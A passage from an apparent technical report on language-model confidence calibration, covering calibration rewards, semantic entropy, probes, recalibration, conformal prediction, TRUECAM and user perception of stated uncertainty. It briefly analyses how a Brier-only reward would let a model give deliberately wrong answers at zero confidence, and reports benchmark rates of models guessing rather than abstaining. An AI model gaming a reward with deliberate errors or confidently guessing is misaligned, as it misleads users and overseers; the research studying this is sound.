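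If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold better than 0% but unsuitable for many uses. There is little sign that major benchmarks have adopted their full proposal, which is to state the penalty for wrong answers and vary it. Laboratories' practice is harder to judge because they rarely publish the rewards they use. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't say by how much.

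### A reward for honest confidence

A threshold only tells a model whether to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a probability as well. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the new method, the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence *q*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

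$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best report is therefore *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

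The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues also show that log loss can't replace the Brier score here, although it is a proper scoring rule. With log loss, an honest answer at 60% would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Giving more weight to correctness would help with this example, but not with questions where the model's best answer has a very small chance of being right.

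This reward in effect trains a model on threshold scoring for all thresholds at once. An equivalent form of the open rubric gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t*, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Its average score is *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − *q*²)/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² and −*q*², which are the rewards in Damani and colleagues' formula.

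### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

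| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
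| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward produced a model with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores a model with 63% accuracy would get by giving every answer 100% confidence. The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also did better than the separate classifier, a second full-sized model trained to judge the first one's answers.

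The improvement in discrimination on HotpotQA is less impressive, because the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than the new stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. Damani and colleagues did not recalibrate those probabilities. Doing so might have matched the new method on familiar questions with far less training. On the other datasets, however, the calibration reward produced a clearly higher AUROC, and recalibration would not have closed that gap.

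Calibration on the other datasets was still poor in absolute terms. An error of 0.21 is too large for an operator to use the model's stated confidence as a probability. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. On HotpotQA, its confidences in competing answers added up to about 100%, as they should, but on the other datasets checked the total was often higher. Totals for ordinary models can be much higher still. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found totals of roughly 198% to 315% across four mutually exclusive options when the answer was presented as the model's own.

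In a second experiment, on mathematics, the reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier had the same calibration error but better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The new method could match that AUROC if the model was first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, but the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

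In further tests by Damani and colleagues, most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the new model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's, and cut the length of its output by more than half. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

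### Learning from agreement between answers

A single right or wrong mark says little about how likely an answer was to be right. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, therefore give the model a more detailed target, which they compute in advance:

1. The model answers each training question several times. A second program converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and an entropy score measures how widely they are spread.
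2. Platt scaling turns the score *s* into a probability of error. It fits two numbers, *A* and *B*, in the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*As* + *B*))), using answers labelled right or wrong.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability, with no extra reward for coming closer than 0.05.

The model needs several answers per question only during training. After training, it reasons about one answer and states its uncertainty. The training changes only a low-rank adapter, which the software can switch on after the model has answered, so the adapter doesn't affect the answers.

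The reward depends on the absolute gap between the stated uncertainty and the target. This works because the target is a probability. If the target were 0 or 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by reporting complete certainty.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and search questions and tested it on similar questions and on grade-school math. They compared their method with a reward based only on the Brier score. That reward did not encourage deliberate errors here because the answers were already fixed.

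| Training | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| None, but reasons before stating uncertainty | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The two trained versions ranked answers about equally well, so the advantage of the entropy target was in calibration. Its calibration error on mathematics was 0.032, which is very low for a subject that was not in the training data, while the Brier reward did not improve calibration on mathematics. But the low error comes from one model and one outside dataset, and calibration can look good on a new task simply because the model's average confidence happens to match its accuracy there.

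### What trained confidence measures

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. They trained an adapter and a small readout to predict, before the model answered each question, the probability the model would give to the correct option. The training and test questions covered different topics.

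Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from taking confidence from a new readout instead of from the models' text, but the main question was what the new readout measured.

Yax and colleagues compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option. They calculated consistency as one minus scaled entropy, one of the two formulas applied earlier to typed decision models. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not, but its consistency is the same either way.

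On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, it correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

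The same pattern held for individual questions. The less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. The correlation was moderate (0.49), so similarity to the training data explained only part of the pattern. Models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own beliefs are on any subject. It can also learn from its past results which kinds of question it answers correctly, but that knowledge applies only to similar questions.

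### Errors that a model makes confidently

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when a model repeatedly picks the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-9B did this on many of the medical questions, and the confidence it was trained to report was far too high on them. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was often close to zero.

Suppose a model gives 100 completely consistent answers, of which 90 are right and 10 repeat popular misconceptions. A confidence of 0.9 for all of them is calibrated but, like the constant scheme in the ten-question example, doesn't distinguish the errors from the right answers. If the model then answers questions in a field where 40 out of 100 consistent answers are misconceptions, 0.9 is far too high, and the consistency of its answers doesn't reveal the drop in accuracy.

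The entropy target gives low uncertainty to any question the model always answers the same way, even when that answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues instead base the reward on whether the answer is correct, so in principle it can teach a model to doubt a particular misconception. Yax and colleagues also trained on correctness, and their results suggest that what a model learns this way will not extend far beyond the subjects in the training data.

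The frequency of confident errors will vary. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Yet even without special training, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. This suggests that a model can have some sign of error that agreement misses, though 17 errors are very few to judge from. Stated confidence was also somewhat unstable, as rewording the request for it without changing the meaning moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

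Yax and colleagues think that some confident errors may be impossible to detect from inside a model, because it can encode a false claim as strongly as a true one. They tested fairly small models on questions that required only recall, so larger models that reason may do better. But if they are right, a new way of reading confidence from the same internal representation would not solve the problem. Detecting these errors would require outside evidence, such as a reliable document or labelled examples from the same field.

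### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience shows how the leading models of late 2026 behave when they don't know an answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly; the rest are refusals and partial answers. The table covers three successive Claude models from Anthropic. The wrong answers for all three, the net scores for the two older models and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 are calculated from the other published figures.

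| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22% | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 24% | 43 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | About 57% |

Fable 5.1 had more knowledge than Fable 5 but also guessed more, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two effects cancelled out. Fable 5.2 gave about half as many wrong answers, even though version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score of any model. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

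Even so, when Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful errors are. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would score 79 − 36 = 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than refusing every question. However, the model might abstain more if it knew the penalty.

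Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%, so a model can avoid guessing without being large or having much knowledge. But a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't prove good judgement. Both Gemini models have lower net scores than Fable 5.2, which gives more wrong answers but also more right ones.

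AA-Omniscience does not measure whether stated confidence is calibrated, and calibration figures for leading models are scattered across narrow tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models matched three written answers to writers of different ages. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% average confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with 76% accuracy and 87% average confidence. Three of the other four models did about as well as chance or worse, with average confidence of 73% to 88%.

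GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence (64%) nearly matched its accuracy (63%). Matching averages don't establish good calibration, though, and the model's stated confidence was much less reliable on the social science labelling tasks described earlier.

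## Estimating and controlling confidence around a finished model

Most organisations that use a language model do not control its training. They can still add checks around the finished model: a confidence score for each answer, a function that turns the score into a probability, and a threshold above which software may act alone. Because these checks leave the weights unchanged, they are a good test of how much deployment can achieve without a new architecture or new training.

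### Agreement between sampled answers

One way to get a score is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
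2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The score is the entropy of the groups, where *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

Suppose the five sampled answers are "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon". Counted as five different strings, they have an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61, the highest possible value. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is

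$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.50$$

A three-to-two split would give 0.67, and five answers with the same meaning would give 0.

This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on a closed model. With access to token probabilities, an operator can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting it once, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. Counting is coarse because five answers can produce only seven different scores. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will also still give the same answer in all five samples 59% of the time.

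Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question in their main tests, which covered six models and five datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Grouping caused some of the remaining errors. In one example, the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave a full date and others only the year.

They split longer texts into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions afresh. On 150 claims from short biographies written by GPT-4, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

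### Errors that the model repeats

Like the consistency measure of Yax and colleagues, semantic entropy can't reveal errors that a model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On four models and two question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

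This failure follows almost directly from the definition, since an answer that never varies has zero entropy. The more informative result is that probes of the models' internal layers also did worse on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 instead of 0.86 to 0.96. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so checking for agreement may miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

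Self-consistent errors were often specific to one model. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second language model process each answer, trained a probe on that model's internal layers, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that detecting such errors requires outside evidence, and a second model is one source of it.

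In long answers, a model that has made a false statement also tends to continue in a way that fits it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The follow-on errors were also almost four times as common. An operator should therefore treat the first flagged claim as a warning about the claims after it, even if they score better.

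### Getting more from fewer samples

Repeated sampling takes the most compute with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tests three of these models on 17 sets of questions. It compares the share of samples that gave the most common answer, the average confidence stated in those samples, and the mean of the two. The table shows the AUROC of each measure.

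| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Using both signals with two samples worked better than using only one signal with eight. With both signals, going from two samples to eight added fairly little outside mathematics. Sampling can therefore take much less computation than the usual ten answers require.

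Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that need only a model's text. No method was best everywhere, but those that combined several signals did well in most conditions. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods, including some that need internal access, and found that two measures of similarity between sampled answers performed best overall, although the results depended on the task. An operator can also sample only when necessary, as in *Learning When to Sample* (2026), which uses signs of uncertainty in a single chain of reasoning to decide whether to generate more.

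### Probes of internal layers

An operator with access to a model's internal layers can avoid repeated sampling by training a probe, as Sarfati and colleagues did for forecasting questions. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) designed a more elaborate probe. For each layer, they fitted two linear models that predict how the layer will change the representation it receives, one using questions the language model had answered correctly and the other using questions it had got wrong. For a new question, the method checks which of the two makes the observed changes more likely, and a final regression combines the results from each layer into one score. The linear models are Bayesian, so they also account for uncertainty in their own weights.

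On multiple-choice questions, the new score had an AUROC of 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.650 for the highest option probability. For three other models the gains were only 0.003 to 0.027, and one of these was not statistically significant. The Bayesian part contributed very little. A regression on the raw values of the internal layers also scored 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, so a simple readout was enough, as it was with Sarfati and colleagues' probe.

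The training set contained about 100,000 questions with known answers, far more than most operators could collect for their own task. On open-ended trivia questions, a simpler probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did better than their probe, which averaged 0.687. They trained the probe on only 400 questions per dataset, which may explain part of the difference. It also got worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets, while semantic entropy needs no training questions.

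*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which a probe predicts semantic entropy, avoiding most of the sampling. The table summarises what the main kinds of score require.

| Score | Access to the model | Labelled answers | Extra computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None | Very little |
| Semantic entropy, from counts | Text | None | Several more answers |
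| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Semantic entropy, from probabilities | Token probabilities | None | Several more answers |
| Probe for correctness | Internal layers | Hundreds to about 100,000 | Very little |

### Turning a score into a probability

A semantic entropy of 0.50 is not a probability, and a stated confidence of 90% may not match how often the model is right. To convert a score *s* into a probability *q* that the answer is right, an operator can fit the Platt scaling formula from the previous section on labelled answers:

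$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

For semantic entropy, *A* is negative, because a higher entropy should give a lower probability. If the score is already a probability *p*, *s* is usually its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Temperature scaling is then the special case in which *B* is 0 and *A* is 1/*τ*.

With a temperature *τ* of 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Temperature scaling can therefore reduce general overconfidence, but it can't help if answers with a probability of 0.5 are right only 30% of the time. Platt scaling can correct this by setting *B* to −0.85.

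Neither method improves the ranking when the task is to judge whether each answer is right. If a right answer and a wrong one both start at 0.9, both end at 0.75. The correction keeps answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Recalibration worked so well for Jev on police reports because Jev already ranked them well.

With three or more answer options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, but not the model's preferred answer to any of them. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 for one question, and 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14 for another. At a temperature of 2, the highest probabilities become 0.57 and 0.53, so the first question moves ahead of the second. Such changes can make the ranking better or worse, because the temperature adds no new information about which answers are right.

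Recalibration can improve the ranking indirectly by putting different scores on the same scale, so that an operator can combine them. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) recalibrated 19 scores on 100 labelled examples and fitted a weighted sum. They tested it with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on trivia and grade-school mathematics, leaving out three scores for GPT-4o-mini because those needed internal access. On the 0-to-1 rejection scale used earlier for diffusion language models, the sum matched the best single score in one of the four tests and beat it by 0.03 or 0.04 in the others. Labelling 100 examples takes little work, but computing that many scores for every answer takes a lot of computation.

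### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

A recalibrated probability is still an estimate. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set will contain the right one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for 99 labelled calibration cases and an error target of 10%:

1. The operator runs the model on the 99 cases, none of which it saw in training. The score of each case is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
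2. The operator sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For *n* cases and an error target *α*, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For each new case, the system returns every answer for which one minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. An insurance claim with a probability of 0.85 for "pay" and 0.15 for "reject" gets the single answer "pay", which software can act on. A claim with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both answers, so a person has to decide.

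The guarantee holds because the new case is, in effect, one more draw from the same source as the calibration cases. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the calibration scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

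The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over new cases and over random choices of the calibration cases. For a particular calibration sample, the true rate can be lower. With 99 calibration cases, it varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The rate can also differ between groups of cases. A system that covers 95% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones meets the 90% target if four-fifths of the cases are easy.

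The guarantee also covers the sets rather than the single answers that software would act on. In a yes/no task, a set with both answers always contains the right one, so every error falls on a case with a single answer. If 60 of 100 cases get a single answer and 10 of the 100 sets are wrong, only 50 of the 60 automatic decisions (83%) are correct.

Free text weakens the method further. A classifier can check every permitted label against the cut-off, but nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so the system has to build its set from a limited number of sampled answers, as several methods in Ou and colleagues' survey do. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of questions, no cut-off can achieve 90% coverage. Calibration is also harder, because someone has to judge whether each sampled answer means the same as the correct one. The resulting set may also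 be less useful, since six alternative paragraphs help much less than two labels.

### Testing the accuracy of automatic decisions

An operator who wants software to act alone needs to know the accuracy of the answers above the threshold, and can measure it directly. After choosing a threshold, the operator applies it to a new labelled sample and counts the errors among the accepted answers. If the true accuracy were only 95%, the probability of 59 right answers in a row would be

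$$0.95^{59} = 0.048$$

After 59 accepted answers without an error, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%. If there is one error, the operator needs 93 accepted answers to make the same claim. To claim at least 99% accuracy with the same confidence, the operator would need 299 accepted answers without an error.

Only answers that the threshold accepts count toward the 59. If it accepts 30% of cases, the operator has to label the answers to about 200 cases to find 59 accepted ones, unless the scores are available before labelling. The operator must also fix the threshold before seeing this sample, because trying many thresholds and keeping one that passes the test would make a lucky result much more likely.

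This test fits selective answering better than conformal prediction does, because it measures the error rate the operator faces. It also works for free text if someone can judge whether each answer is right. Like conformal prediction, it assumes that future cases will resemble the labelled ones.

### Thresholds on new kinds of questions

Bakman and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used 500 questions from one dataset to choose thresholds meant to catch a given share of a model's wrong answers, then applied those thresholds to 1,000 trivia questions. The table shows the average gap between the intended and actual share of errors caught for Llama-3-8B. A gap of 0.25 could mean that a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors catches only 55%.

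| Score | Threshold from the same trivia set | Threshold from search queries | Threshold from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Similarity of sampled answers (SumEigV) | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| Probe of internal layers (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

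Most scores were reliable when the data matched, but much less reliable when the thresholds came from mathematics data. Semantic entropy was among the most stable scores. For GPT-4o-mini, most gaps were between 0.05 and 0.08 even with matching data, so 500 labelled questions did not guarantee a precise threshold.

Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on how well most scores ranked answers. An instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation worsened the rankings more, particularly for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement were less affected. Users who can write their own prompts could therefore weaken the check without changing the question. Most scores also performed worse on separate claims in long answers than on short answers.

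### TRUECAM and the meaning of "wrapper"

TRUECAM, a system for distinguishing two types of lung cancer on microscope slides, combines several of these methods. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in June 2026. An earlier preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes TRUECAM as a "wrapper" for models with different architectures, which suggests that hospitals could add it to a finished network.

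TRUECAM replaces the network's final layer with a Gaussian process and usually adds spectral normalisation, as in the distance-based design described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained the modified version of Inception-v3, an older image classifier, from scratch. With large pretrained pathology models, they kept most of the backbone but still trained a new final layer. An operator could add the other parts of TRUECAM to a finished classifier without changing the network. These include conformal prediction and screening based on the classifier's own probabilities. They also include a separate model, which Zhang and colleagues used with the pretrained models, that identifies ambiguous parts of each slide so that the system can discard them.

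Zhang and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to an ordinary Inception-v3 and to one with dropout sampling, which helps separate the effect of conformal prediction from that of the new readout. All three versions met their coverage targets, so the guarantee did not depend on the new readout. But the Gaussian process version was more useful. Without conformal prediction, it raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%. With conformal prediction and an error target of 1%, it gave a single correct answer for 23% more patients than the dropout version, which did about as well as the ordinary network. On slides from a second collection, the gain was 84%.

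The complete system, with a 5% error target, abstained on about 15 of 89 test patients and misclassified fewer than 4. The ordinary network misclassified 14.

Stricter targets left much more work for pathologists. With a 1% target and no removal of ambiguous regions, 1.9% of the single answers were wrong, which shows that the error rate of the automatic decisions can differ from that of the sets. The reported gain over dropout implies that only about a third of patients received a single correct answer. One reason is the small calibration sample. With 100 patients and a 1% target, the cut-off is the highest of the 100 scores, so one unusual patient can determine how often the system abstains.

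Zhang and colleagues also mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, such as bladder cancer. Without screening, coverage fell to 0.478, about half the target of 0.95. This is expected, because conformal prediction cannot detect cases outside its scope, and no set of lung cancer types can contain the right answer for a patient with bladder cancer.

Screening worked better with the modified network, whose AUROC for separating lung from other cancers was 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the ordinary one. But a threshold that caught 99% of the other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cancer patients. TRUECAM therefore lets some other cancers pass the screen and enlarges its prediction sets to compensate. This brought coverage back close to the target for a range of mixtures, but led to more abstentions.

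### What labels and sampling cost

These results suggest that a guarantee doesn't require a new architecture. Conformal prediction and a tested threshold work with any model that produces a score. But they control errors by passing cases to people, and they pass on fewer cases when the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. TRUECAM's new readout and training improved that separation, which recalibration could not have done.

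An operator of a finished language model can improve the separation too, but this takes extra computation for every answer. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires generating ten answers and making between 18 and 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, depending on how many distinct meanings the answers have. The extra computation is minor for a legal opinion but substantial for sorting millions of messages, where a single pass through a typed decision model uses far less. For reasoning models, combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples is a good compromise.

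Labelling costs less if the task is narrow and stable, because a few hundred labels are enough to recalibrate a score, choose a threshold and test it. The cost grows with the number of settings, because each needs its own sample. For the second slide collection, Zhang and colleagues calibrated TRUECAM on 100 labelled patients from that collection. A company that answers customers in 20 languages would need 20 samples. A general chatbot has no fixed population of questions to sample, because its users can ask about anything.

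## Showing reasoning and confidence to the people who use them

For a general chatbot, the last check on many answers is the person who reads them. In September 2026, Philogène, whose company Stravito stands to gain from the argument, put that reader's needs first in an article on the technology site TechRadar. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People act on what they see, not on probabilities inside the model.
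2. If they can see the reasoning behind an answer, they can find errors in it.
3. If they can see how confident the model is, they can decide how much weight to give the answer.
4. A better display therefore improves decisions more than a better network would.

Some academic researchers hold similar views. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) made the case in the title of their paper, *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. Alexander Berman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on explainable AI, says in the University of Gothenburg's *How AI can become more transparent and reliable* that people must be able to assess whether a decision is well founded.

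Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on uncertainty in language model agents, argue that text can express much more about uncertainty than a single number can. A model could give the possible answers, the reason it is unsure which is right, and the information that would settle the question. For example, "either 1841 or 1843, because two biographies give different years, and the parish register would settle it" shows that the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than chance, which a probability of 0.5 can't show.

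Concern about transparency can also raise questions about architecture. In Berman's approach, a language model may interpret the user's question or adapt the wording of a reply, but it is only one component of the system. In the Institute for Futures Studies' interview *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*, Emma Engström sees a problem in transformers because they improve by becoming larger and more complex.

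### What readers take from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its users. Participants read a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC of the participants' estimates and of the model's confidence.

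| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers' advantage over the chance level of 0.5 was only 33% to 41% of the models'. This is good evidence for the transparency argument, because the models had useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

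Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The size of this error is partly due to Steyvers and colleagues including many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and the same level of trust would be less misplaced on easier questions.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone.

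Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sound too sure. Training on human preferences may favour long, detailed explanations because people like them. Alternatively, a model that has already written its answer may then write whatever best fits that answer. The second reason concerns how transformers generate text, but a model can partly avoid the problem by reasoning before it answers.

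The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which a reader had seen "not sure" on a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" on a medium one or "sure" on a high one. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, without any change to the model.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to replace it. A warning is more likely to help in practice, where a reader could also look the answer up or ask an expert.

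### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all use the internet. Some participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. These answers were right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt.

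| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Correct overall | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
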